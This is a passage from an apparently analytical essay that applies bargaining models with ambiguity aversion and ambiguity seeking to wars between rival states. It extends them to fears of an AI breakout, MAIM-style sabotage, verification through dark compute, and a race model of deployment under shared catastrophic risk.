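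Better information can also undo a settlement between cautious rivals. Suppose A and B agree to an equal split, and new intelligence then shows both that A has a 70 percent chance of winning. A now wants at least 60 percent of the prize. A new settlement is still possible, but the old one no longer holds unless it included a way to revise the shares. The well-placed spies that Delaney recommends as a remedy for private information could have this side effect.

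It may be hard to tell whether intelligence reports would change a government's mind. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (2018) notes that maxmin cannot separate a person's beliefs from her attitude to uncertainty. A government that plans for a 30 percent chance of victory may have evidence that its chance could be that low, or it may have a higher estimate and be very cautious.

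### When both sides hope for the best

Under alpha-maxmin, A values war at $\alpha l + (1-\alpha)h - c_A$. B wins whenever A loses, so its best case is $l$ and its worst is $h$, and it values war at $\alpha(1-h) + (1-\alpha)(1-l) - c_B$. The bargaining range is empty if these two values add up to more than 1, which happens when

$$(1 - 2\alpha)(h - l) > c_A + c_B$$

In the example the interval is 0.4 wide and the combined costs are 0.2, so the range is empty if $\alpha$ is below 0.25. For that to happen, both governments would have to value a bet on the unknown urn at more than 60 dollars. The table shows how the result depends on the interval and on the cost of war.

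| A's chance of winning | A's share in a settlement under maxmin, costs of 0.1 each | $\alpha$ below which the range is empty, costs of 0.1 each | $\alpha$ below which the range is empty, costs of 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 0.35 to 0.65 | Never empty | 0.30 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.30 to 0.70 | Never empty | 0.40 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10% to 90% | 0 to 1 | 0.375 | 0.475 |
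| 0% to 100% | 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

A side with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 is neutral towards ambiguity, so the last column describes rivals who lean only slightly towards the best case. As with risk, a weak preference is enough to rule out a settlement when fighting costs little compared with the prize. But even a strong preference doesn't rule one out if the two sides know the odds fairly precisely. With costs of 0.1 each, a settlement always exists for rivals who can estimate A's chance to within 10 percentage points either way.

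A more cautious rival can again keep the peace at its own expense. If the two sides have different attitudes, the range is empty when

$$(1 - \alpha_A - \alpha_B)(h - l) > c_A + c_B$$

If A considers only its best case, it wants at least 60 percent of the prize. A neutral B wants at least 40 percent, so exactly one division is acceptable to both. A maxmin B would accept as little as 20 percent, so A could get anything from 60 to 80 percent. If B follows maxmin, A's optimism can never eliminate the range of divisions acceptable to both, because the left side of the condition is never above zero.

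Each government therefore has a reason to let an optimist negotiate for it, just as it has a reason to choose a bold adviser. Eichberger and colleagues find that the owner of a firm can likewise gain by hiring a manager who is more optimistic than the owner about what a competitor will do.

As with attitudes to risk, war becomes more likely if A cannot tell whether B is cautious or optimistic. A fully cautious B would let A have 80 percent of the prize, and a fully optimistic B only 40 percent. If A is neutral, it also values war at 40 percent of the prize, so it will demand 80 percent if there is any chance that B is cautious, and an optimistic B will fight.

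Ordinary risk aversion works in the other direction. Two sides who consider only their best case each value war at 0.6, but both would rather have half the prize for certain if their $\rho$ is below about 0.74.

### Optimism without disagreement

Two governments that consider only the best case both act as if they had a 70 percent chance of winning. From outside, they look like the governments in Fearon's first explanation for war, each of which has private reasons to expect victory. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, which *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) defines as inconsistent beliefs about who will win. But these two governments share the belief that A's chance is somewhere between 30 and 70 percent, and each gives more weight to the end of the range that favours it.

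The difference matters because players can reason their way out of ordinary mutual optimism. In Fey and Ramsay's example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They can then agree to a contest, which the higher number wins, but each must pay a small fee to take part. If Alice thinks only about her own roll, she will play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob reasons in the same way, he never plays with less than a 4, so her 4 can at best tie. Once both players realise this, neither will play with a 4, which rules out a 5 for the same reason. Even a 6 can then only tie with another 6, which isn't worth the fee, so nobody plays.

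A rational government should infer that a rival willing to fight probably knows something discouraging about the government's own chances. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause a war if both sides have to choose to fight, either can choose a settlement instead, and both know that war is wasteful. The result holds even if leaders make some mistakes in processing information.

An ambiguity-seeking government learns nothing about the odds from its rival's willingness to fight, because it already knows everything the rival knows about them. It learns only that the rival likes ambiguity too. The two could exchange all their military secrets and still fight, unless those secrets narrowed the interval of possible odds.

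Fighting may narrow the interval of possible odds. If a few weeks of war showed that the sides were evenly matched, the bargaining range from 40 to 60 percent would reappear, as long as the remaining costs were still 0.1 each. Wars that begin because both sides like unknown odds should therefore tend to be short when early battles are informative. A contest that one cyberattack could decide might not leave time to learn the odds.

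### Why a fair coin does not help

A coin toss could replace a war between rivals who like risk, but not one between rivals who like ambiguity. If each side considers only its best case, it values the war at 0.6 and would refuse a fair coin toss, which is worth 0.5. A weighted coin wouldn't help, because each side would want at least a 60 percent chance of winning. Risk-neutral rivals value a known chance of winning everything as much as the same share of the prize, so they can't agree on a coin toss if they can't agree on how to divide the prize.

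Both sides would accept a costless contest whose odds were as uncertain as those of the war. A neutral country could fill an urn with 100 balls, including at least 30 red and 30 black, and keep the ratio secret. If A wins on red and B wins on black, each side values the draw at 0.7. They must not assign the colours by coin toss, because that would give each side an even chance overall, whatever the urn contained, and so remove the ambiguity that made the contest attractive.

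The loser of such a draw would be even harder to restrain than the loser of a coin toss. The draw provides no information about the war, so a loser left with nothing would still think its chance of victory might be as high as 70 percent. It would accept the result only if the highest chance it considered possible fell to 10 percent.

A better contract would have the rivals conduct a joint military assessment of A's chance of winning and give A that percentage of the prize. Before the assessment, each side hopes for a favourable result and values the contract at 0.7, more than it values fighting. Once the odds are known, neither side would rather fight than accept a share equal to its chance of winning. The contract therefore needs no outside enforcement as long as the odds stay the same.

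The odds are hard to measure without a war. Each side would have to reveal weapons that may lose their value once the other side knows about them, and each would have a reason to bluff. The estimate would not have to be exact, though. In the example, it could be off by up to 10 percentage points either way.

### Why cautious people do not bet against each other

Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999), in *Sharing Beliefs*, asked when people who follow maxmin would bet against each other. They assumed that people are risk-averse and that the total amount of money is fixed, so a bet only transfers money between people. They proved that the best arrangements include no bets exactly when there is at least one probability that everyone considers possible.

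Suppose two people could contribute to a 100-dollar pot that one of them wins if it rains and the other if it stays dry, and that the stakes are small enough for risk aversion to hardly matter. The first thinks the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 percent, and the second thinks it is between 50 and 80. If the first bets on dry weather, her worst case is a 40 percent chance of winning, so she would contribute at most 40 dollars. The second, betting on rain, would contribute at most 50, which leaves the pot 10 dollars short. If the first instead put the chance of rain between 30 and 40 percent, she would contribute up to 60 dollars and the bet could go ahead.

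Billot and colleagues describe people whose estimates overlap as being in a "grey area" between agreeing and disagreeing, where their beliefs differ but not enough for them to bet with each other.

War destroys part of what is being fought over, so two cautious governments can settle if their ranges of estimates overlap at all. In the earlier example of drawing lots, each government lost 0.02 by fighting, each thought it had a 53 percent chance of winning, and no coin could satisfy both. Now suppose each thinks its chance is between 48 and 58 percent and follows maxmin, so it plans for 48 percent. A's share in a settlement can then be anything from 46 to 54 percent. Caution about the odds weakens Fearon's first explanation for war, because a small disagreement no longer prevents a deal.

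Billot and colleagues also take the rarity of bets as evidence that people don't rely on single probabilities. If they did, almost any difference of opinion would be a reason to bet. The rarity of bets is also weak evidence against a widespread love of ambiguity. Two people who considered only their best case would each pay up to 70 dollars for opposite sides of a 100-dollar bet on the urn with 30 to 70 red balls, and they could find such bets everywhere. But this is evidence about people in general, and a war could result from just two governments with an unusual love of ambiguity.

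### When the other side's conduct is unknown

Most published models of ambiguity in conflict concern what other players want or will do, not who would win a war. *Ambiguity aversion in the all-pay auction and war of attrition* (Stong, 2018) studies contests in which maxmin players do not know how much their rivals value the prize. In a war of attrition, where players keep paying until one gives up, ambiguity can lead all of them to give up sooner. In an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins, ambiguity makes players with low values bid less and players with high values bid more.

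Stong lists research contests as a possible application of the all-pay auction. If an AI race resembles such an auction, cautious governments will not necessarily race more slowly. The government that cares most about winning may spend more in case its rival cares just as much. Players in the auction cannot divide the prize, so the results cover how much a contest wastes but not whether a settlement exists.

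Hanany and colleagues show how an outsider might use ambiguity to make peace. In their example, two small countries are negotiating, and a large country wants them to agree. If talks fail and the large country stays neutral, each small country gets 6. If it instead punishes one of them, that country gets 0 and the other gets 10. Peace gives 5 to the small country the large one favours and 4 to the other.

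If the small countries know the odds of punishment, at least one of them prefers failure, because failure gives them a total of at least 10 and peace gives them only 9. But suppose the large country will certainly punish one of them, and each thinks its own chance of being punished could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Under maxmin, each expects only 3 from failure and at least 4 from peace, so both agree to peace. Hanany and colleagues use the smooth model, where keeping the odds unknown works if the small countries are averse enough to ambiguity. It would backfire with ambiguity-seeking countries, because each would hope for a 70 percent chance that the other was punished and would value failure at 7.

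In Eichberger and colleagues' model, each side decides how much effort to put into a peace process without knowing what the other will do. Full effort by both brings peace, which is worth 1 to each. Lesser efforts bring small benefits, and effort itself counts as a loss. Suppose full effort counts as a loss of 0.5 and brings a side only 0.1 if the other does nothing. Each side then gains 0.5 overall from peace but loses 0.4 if it makes the effort alone. Without ambiguity, two outcomes are stable: both sides make a full effort, or neither makes any.

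Eichberger and colleagues assume that each side doesn't fully trust its own expectation about the other, and so gives extra weight to the other's best and worst possible responses. With these numbers, if both sides give more than half of the total weight to the best response, peace is the only stable outcome. If they give more than half to the worst, the process collapses even if each side expected the other to cooperate.

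A 2007 version of *Ambiguity and Social Interaction* offers Northern Ireland as an example, quoting the former Irish prime minister Garret FitzGerald, who thought that the peace process would not have come so far without ambiguity in every part of it. The quotation is weaker support than it seems, because FitzGerald meant deliberate vagueness about the parties' commitments. Vague terms can leave the odds of cooperation unknown, but they can also help simply by letting each side tell its supporters a different story.

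Optimism helps peace in this model because the government doesn't know whether its rival will keep the peace, and a cautious government may fight rather than take that risk. In the calculations about war, optimism hurts peace because the government doesn't know who would win, and a cautious government avoids fighting.

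## When the peace is the uncertain option: worst-case reasoning about a rival's AI

When nobody knows who would win a war, a government that plans for the worst prefers to settle, as long as it knows what the settlement will bring. With advanced AI, the settlement may be the less certain option. Suppose the United States and China agree to divide the gains from AI and to limit what each may build. Either could then attempt a breakout, secretly or suddenly building a much stronger system to take all the gains for itself. If nobody knows how likely a breakout is, a government that plans for the worst may prefer to fight.

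### When each side fears a breakout

The calculations below apply the maxmin rule to Fearon's model and are not published results. Suppose A and B know that a war between them has even odds and would cost each of them 0.2, so that war is worth 0.3 to each. They could split the prize evenly instead, but one of them might later break out. If A does so with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, the split is worth

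$$a + \frac{1-a-b}{2}$$

to A. Both sides believe that each probability could be anything from 0 to $q$. A's worst case is that B's chance of breaking out is $q$ and its own is 0, while B's worst case is the reverse. Each side therefore values the even split at $0.5(1-q)$, and both prefer war if $q$ is above 0.4. No other division helps, because in their worst cases the two sides' shares are worth only $1-q$ in total, while war is worth 0.6 to them together.

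Two expected-utility maximisers would settle here. If both think each side has a 10 percent chance of breaking out, the even split is worth 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5 to each. A breakout only moves the prize from one side to the other, so equal chances cancel out. If A is more likely to break out, it can compensate B with a larger share in the meantime. Compensation fails only when A's chance is above 70 percent. B would then rather fight than hold even the whole prize until A took it, which is the ordinary commitment problem.

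Blaming all the danger on the rival is partly reasonable, because a government with no plans to cheat knows this about itself and cannot know it about its rival. Since this knowledge is private, the assumption of common beliefs is at its weakest here. A government that was sure of its own honesty and maximised expected utility would fight only if its best estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat was above 40 percent, whereas under maxmin it would fight if it merely couldn't rule out a chance that high.

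The result also holds only if the two sides' chances can differ. If both sides know their chances are equal, perhaps because they have the same technology and inspectors, the even split is worth 0.5 to each however large the danger is.

### Comparing the ambiguity of peace with the ambiguity of war

If A's chance of winning a war could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, each side plans for 30 percent and values war at only 0.1. Both then prefer war only if $q$ is above 0.8. In general, with $l$ and $h$ as the lowest and highest odds they consider possible, no settlement exists if

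$$q > (h - l) + c_A + c_B$$

The rivals fight only if the ambiguity of peace exceeds the ambiguity of war plus the costs of war. The table gives the value of $q$ above which they fight.

| Cost of war to each side | A's chance of winning is known | It is between 40% and 60% | It is between 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
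| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Never |

Whether the rivals settle or fight depends on how uncertain they are about the chance of a breakout, not on how likely a breakout is. If war costs each side 0.2 and its odds are known, they settle when both know that each side's chance of a breakout is between 20 and 50 percent, a range of only 30 points. They fight when the chance is between 0 and 45 percent, even though a breakout may then be much less likely.

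Less extreme caution raises the threshold that $q$ must exceed, from 0.4 to 0.8 under alpha-maxmin with $\alpha = 0.75$. Two ambiguity-neutral rivals never fight for this reason. Optimists like the settlement because each hopes to be the one that breaks it.

Better information about the war can therefore rule out every settlement, not just upset an existing one. Suppose $q$ is 0.6 and the odds of victory are somewhere between 30 and 70 percent, so the rivals settle. A joint war game then shows that they are evenly matched. The threshold falls to 0.4, and both prefer to fight.

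If the leading country is the only one that could break out, it can again keep the peace by taking less. With known even odds and costs of 0.2, a fearful B accepts 70 percent of the prize as long as $q$ is below about 57 percent.

Patell and Guest argue that uncertainty makes a rival easier to reassure. China may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use one to threaten China's survival. If China thinks each of these is 50 percent likely, and independent of the others, the chance of all three is 12.5 percent. This low chance favours peace if China maximises expected utility. But if China follows maxmin and thinks each could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent likely, it plans for the worst case, a 73 percent chance of all three. That can be high enough for China to reject peace, so the argument holds only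 for rivals who average over their doubts.

### If any capability may be imagined

The value of $q$ depends on which breakouts a government considers possible. Fearon discusses this problem under the heading "AGI Calvinball" in his essay for Perry World House's 2025 collection, after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. He argues that if analysts may assume AI could have any power the laws of physics allow, they can imagine endless threats and no protection against them. The only rational course would then be to destroy all work on such AI everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Fearon wants people to limit what they imagine and does not recommend such a campaign.

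Maxmin leads to Fearon's conclusion only if a government is more willing to imagine the worst about its rival's AI than about the war. If a breakout could be certain, $q$ is 1 in the worst case, so the even split is worth nothing, while war is worth 0.3. But a government that allows for any possibility about its rival's AI should do the same for the war. It would then prefer even the worst peace, just as a maxmin government with no idea of the odds would rather surrender than fight.

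A government can't use maxmin to choose a policy until someone decides which possibilities to admit. The rule can also produce sudden changes of policy. Suppose a government has planned for a 10 percent chance of breakout, and a single intelligence report about a new kind of AI system persuades it that a 60 percent chance is possible. It would now fight, even if its best guess had hardly changed.

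Fearon suggests some limits on what an AI could do. No AI could predict which way a general will attack if he decides by tossing a coin in private, or forecast the result of a long and complicated chain of events. A brilliant weapon design still needs factories, and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair reason not to set $q$ at zero, but it doesn't determine what value between 0 and 1 a government should use.

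### Why nuclear deterrence might survive a breakout

Fearon's more persuasive argument is that a nuclear-armed victim of a breakout could probably still retaliate. To dominate it completely, the country with superior AI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of the victim's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them, and he thinks both are unlikely.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could make it harder by using decoys or by hiding weapons on the seabed or inside the attacker's own territory. A cyberattack on the defender's communications would probably disable its forces only for a while, and the defender could protect those systems by disconnecting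 them from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a country from smuggling in small nuclear devices, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon doubts that AI would detect every such attempt.

He gives North Korea as an example. Its economy is tiny compared with South Korea's or America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Similarly, an enormous economic lead from AI would not let a country conquer a rival that could still destroy its cities.

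If this is right, a breakout would not take the whole prize. Suppose nuclear weapons guarantee the victim at least 30 percent of it. This is as much as the victim could expect from war in the example with known even odds, so no fear of a breakout could make it prefer to fight.

Fearon says that even an advanced AI could not reliably estimate the chance that a first strike would succeed. A cautious attacker assumes the chance is low and holds back. But a cautious defender, faced with the same uncertainty, assumes the chance is high and may attack before the rival's AI improves. Fearon is more worried about mutual fear in a crisis than about a planned attack. He also accepts that AI may weaken existing nuclear forces and that the effort to restore them could be dangerous.

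### The one per cent doctrine, and fights that could go nuclear

The best-known worst-case rule in recent American policy is the one percent doctrine. In late 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney discussed reports that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. He argued that even if the chance was only 1 percent, the United States had to respond as though it were certain. The journalist Ron Suskind reported the remark in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) and said the idea guided much of the administration's later policy, including the invasion of Iraq. The United States did not find the stockpiles of banned weapons that it had cited as a main reason for that war.

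This rule is much more extreme than maxmin, which doesn't inflate the worst probability. If the worst chance of a breakout is 1 percent, an even split is still worth 0.495 under maxmin. War would be better only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting were less than 1 percent of the prize. Under Cheney's rule the split is worth nothing, so a government would fight even if war were worth only slightly more than nothing.

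Cheney's rule doesn't help a government choose when fighting also risks catastrophe. A government that treats a 1 percent chance of a breakout as certain should treat a 1 percent chance of nuclear retaliation the same way, and then it can neither settle nor fight. The problem was less obvious in 2001, when the possible targets had no nuclear weapons that could reach American cities.

Maxmin can at least compare the two dangers. Return to known even odds and costs of 0.2, and let $q$ be 0.6, so that the rivals would fight if war could not go nuclear. Now suppose that it could, with a probability of anything up to $n$, and that nuclear war is ten times as far below defeat as victory is above it. In the worst case, war is worth

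$$0.3(1-n) - 10n$$

which is less than the split's 0.2 if $n$ is above about 1 percent. A government that plans for the worst would therefore accept a settlement it deeply distrusted if it couldn't rule out a 1 percent chance of nuclear war.

The balance changes if a rival's breakout would also be ten times as bad as an ordinary defeat, perhaps because the winner would destroy the loser's state. Each side then fights if the highest chance of breakout it considers possible exceeds the highest chance of nuclear war by about 2 percentage points. There is little evidence for either estimate, so the decision would depend on which disaster leaders found easier to imagine.

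### Would leaders attack a rival's AI programme?

Most researchers who have studied whether states would go to war to stop a rival from developing AGI are fairly sceptical that they would. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think war is relatively more likely if a country already has AGI and attacks to preserve its monopoly.

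In a later version, which Clark (2025) quotes in his newsletter *Import AI 430*, the risk depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage. Even then, they would have to believe they could use force without starting a general war. In the terms used above, they would need a high $q$ and a low $n$.

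Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. It's also hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they note the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Worst-case reasoning might therefore have little effect for years and then suddenly matter a lot.

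Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect stability more than the true rate of progress does. He advises the leading country to avoid overselling AGI's military power, though he concedes that companies looking for investment have strong incentives to oversell it. Clark sees a similar dilemma, because teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. In the breakout model, a rival that hears boasts about an approaching superintelligence has reason to raise its estimate of $q$.

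Mueller takes some comfort from the fact that leaders are usually reluctant to knowingly take large risks when they go to war. This is reassuring only if they see peace as the safer choice. He notes that strategic desperation drove Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, and he thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate if they were about to lose the AGI race decisively. But they might also have no interest in attacking, because China could let American companies make the discoveries, copy them, and try to put them to better use.

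### Whether faster progress would reduce the danger

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that the danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when states will be deeply uncertain about each other's abilities and intentions. She follows the political scientist Robert Jervis in arguing that states assume the worst when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

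She concludes that faster development could be safer if rivals can watch each other's progress, because it would shorten this period. Once AGI exists, governments could also use it to simulate crises and see how the other side might interpret a threat. Rivals whose forecasts agreed would be less likely to misread each other.

Most of this benefit comes from the transparency, which Kreps assumes is moderate, not from the speed. Faster progress in secret would give a rival less time to notice a breakout, so a cautious government would have to plan for a higher $q$. Speed also brings the corner-cutting that Brundage warns about. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period may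 be short anyway, and governments have little time to arrange the transparency.

### Deterring a breakout by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the fear of breakout to create stability. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence alone, so it would not try.

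Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own probability for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- It will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks will delay American development. One objection to the second claim is that progress has no clear red line, so the United States could advance in steps too small to provoke an attack. Delaney replies that vague limits can deter too. Nobody has announced exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

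A credible threat of sabotage could lower $q$. If it prevented half of all breakouts, a $q$ of 0.6 would fall to 0.3, which is low enough for a settlement when each side would lose 0.2 by fighting. But the weapons used for sabotage could also reduce the losses from war. If they let a country fight for the whole prize with a loss of only 0.02 to each side, a $q$ of 0.04 would be enough to start a war, and 0.3 is far above that.

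Michael Mazarr of RAND is more critical. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides constantly threaten to strike first.

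Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no moment when one country gains complete superiority. He therefore proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, keep up with each other's progress, and make their societies and data centres harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over winning the race or slowing it down.

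Resilience helps to prevent war by making an attack less rewarding. Mazarr's suggestions include hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make them harder for a rival to attack. But the rival would also find it harder to tell whether the facilities were part of a breakout, so its worst case would get worse. Mueller notes a related conflict, that a country cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that would reassure its rival.

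### How verification could lower the worst case

Delaney thinks verification is crucial to the stability of any such arrangement. Suppose that $q$ is 0.6 without inspections and that inspectors who detect a breakout can always stop it in time. If war has known odds and costs each side 0.2, the two sides settle if inspectors are sure to catch at least a third of breakouts. If war costs each side 0.02, inspectors must be sure to catch at least 93 percent.

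A government that follows maxmin cares about the lowest detection rate it considers possible, not the average. If inspectors might catch anywhere from 20 to 95 percent of breakouts, it would act as if they caught 20 percent. That rate leaves $q$ at 0.48 and is not enough for peace even in the first case. Three independent methods that each caught at least 20 percent would together catch at least 49 percent, which would be enough. But both governments would need to be confident that no single trick could defeat all three.

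Brundage describes a method for addressing the worst case directly. A chip can carry out only a limited number of computations per second, and few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could estimate how much computing power a country has and ask what it used that power for. Any computing power the country could not account for is "dark compute". Inspectors would need to show that the dark compute was too small for a breakout, but they would not need to understand every AI system. If a discovery made AI much more efficient, however, even a small amount of dark compute might be enough.

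In the collection's final essay, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are closely connected. This worsens the problem, raised by Katzke and Futerman, that inspectors may learn unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies instead agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. This might calm fears about ordinary weapons, but it would do less about a breakout, since a government planning one would have a strong reason to disguise the system as civilian.

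Poor security could serve as a crude form of verification. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the strongest protection against spies, so that rivals can see what they are building. But weaker security would also let rivals steal the systems, and might help a follower catch up or attempt its own breakout.

Watching a rival's computers cannot reveal what its government will want in five years. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A sincere promise from today's president may not bind the next one, and power may change the ambitions of the president who made it. Delaney suggests that better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep their treaties, but even a perfect lie detector would test only what the present leaders now intend. A government that plans for the worst would be more reassured by what Patell and Guest call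 foreclosure guarantees, which make it difficult or impossible for the stronger country to destroy its rival, whatever the stronger country's leaders later want. One of Delaney's ideas, an AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others, would be such a guarantee if the rival could confirm that nobody could retrain it.

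## Why rivals may race towards dangerous AI even when neither likes risk

A government might press ahead with an AI system that it thinks has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe because it likes risk and sees the race as a lottery for the prize, but it might also do so while disliking risk. The choice reveals a taste for gambling only if a safer option exists, and in a race, stopping may not make anyone safer. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Fear of a rival's project is enough to explain why he supported the bomb.

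### Why a shared catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the AI race as a game of timing in which two risk-neutral states each decide when to deploy AGI. Waiting leaves more time for safety research, but the other state may deploy first and take most or all of the prize. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both states suffer the same loss, whichever deployed it.

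Let $V$ be the value of AGI, $\pi$ the chance that it is safe, $D$ each state's loss in a catastrophe, $I$ the cost of deploying, and $S$ the share of the prize that goes to the state that comes second. Moving first is worth $L$ and moving second is worth $F$:

$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

Suppose the first state to deploy takes the whole prize, worth 100, and deploying costs 10. The system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Moving first is then worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and moving second is worth −200. Both states would be better off if nobody deployed, but a state that expects its rival to deploy gains 70 by going first. If each state would instead lose 100,000 in a catastrophe, the two values are −19,930 and −20,000, and the gain from going first is still 70. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

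Two thresholds follow from these payoffs. A state would rather be first than second if

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

which is 12.5 with these numbers. Deploying has a positive expected value only if

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}$$

which is 262.5. Tan calls the gap between them the "suicide region", because states there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A costlier catastrophe raises the second threshold and leaves the first where it was, so the region grows. If the second state gets nothing, the region exists whenever a catastrophe is possible and costs anything at all. If it gets a share, $D$ has to exceed $SI/[(1-2S)(1-\pi)]$. (Tan prints a different condition, which does not follow from the two thresholds.)

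Lowering the chance of safety does not help much either. With a prize of 100, each state would rather be first than second as long as the system is more than 10 percent likely to be safe.

The states in Tan's model are neutral towards risk, but making them cautious would change little. The chance of catastrophe is the same whether a state goes first or second, so the choice depends on the difference between winning and losing if the system is safe. Even a very risk-averse state prefers to win, provided that deploying costs it little. An observer who sees a state deploy under these conditions learns almost nothing about its attitude to risk.

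Nuclear deterrence differs because a state that does not strike first can keep the peace it already has, so waiting is worth 0 instead of −200. With the same numbers, a first strike would be better than waiting only if the prize were worth more than 262.5, and more destructive weapons would raise that threshold.

### Whether waiting can last

Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between waiting and deploying only under that assumption. If a state is sure its rival will never deploy, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth −130, so it waits. Two states will therefore both hold back if they trust each other and both rush if they don't.

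This trust may be hard to maintain if the situation is going to change. Suppose both states expect the prize to grow until it is worth more than 262.5. One of them will want to deploy at that point, so the other has a reason to deploy just before, which gives the first a reason to deploy even earlier. The same reasoning repeats for earlier and earlier dates, back to when the prize is worth only 12.5. Progress in safety research can have the same effect. With a prize of 100, deploying becomes worthwhile once the system is about 92 percent likely to be safe, so each state wants to deploy shortly before the other reaches that point.

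Despite this reasoning, both states would still hold back if they expected that winning would never be worth the danger, or if an agreement let each stop the other from deploying early. Tan thinks verification would calm the race while neither state is close to AGI, but could cause a final rush once a lagging state sees that its rival is nearly ready.

### How much of the prize the loser would need

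Sharing the prize reduces the advantage of being first. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a promise to distribute exceptional profits from AI, and calculates the share for second place that closes the suicide region:

$$S^* = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I + 2(1-\pi)D}$$

In the example, this share is 48.8 percent. At that share, a state wants to be first only when deployment would also benefit the two states together. If each state would lose 100,000 in a catastrophe, the share rises to 49.99 percent, because a worse catastrophe makes deployment a mistake even for much larger prizes, and when the prize is very large, even a small difference between first and second place exceeds the loss from deploying. If the prize stayed at 100, a share of 43.75 percent would be enough to stop either state from wanting to go first.

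Tan assumes that the winner will dominate the other state completely, so the clause has the usual commitment problem and would have to take effect before anyone had won.

Tan's other proposal makes unsafe deployment more expensive. A state would deposit money with an independent custodian and forfeit it by deploying a system without a safety certificate. To match the interests of both states, the deposit would have to equal twice one state's loss in a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this for a global disaster, but even a smaller deposit would raise the value at which states start to race.

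The cancellation is incomplete if each state thinks its own system is safer. The advantage of going first then increases by

$$D(\pi_{self} - \pi_{rival})$$

which Tan calls the saviour premium. If a state puts its own chance of success at 85 percent and its rival's at 80, the premium is 50 when a catastrophe costs 1,000, and 5,000 when it costs 100,000. The more such a state fears a catastrophe, the more it hurries. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of several AI companies.

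Two rivals who both reason this way disagree about the facts, since they cannot both be the safer one. If they agreed that A's system was safer by the same 5 percentage points, the premium would work against B. With a prize of 100, B would let A go first if a catastrophe cost more than 1,400. Agreement about whose system is safer could therefore end a race that a shared fear of catastrophe could not.

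### What changes if the rival might hold back

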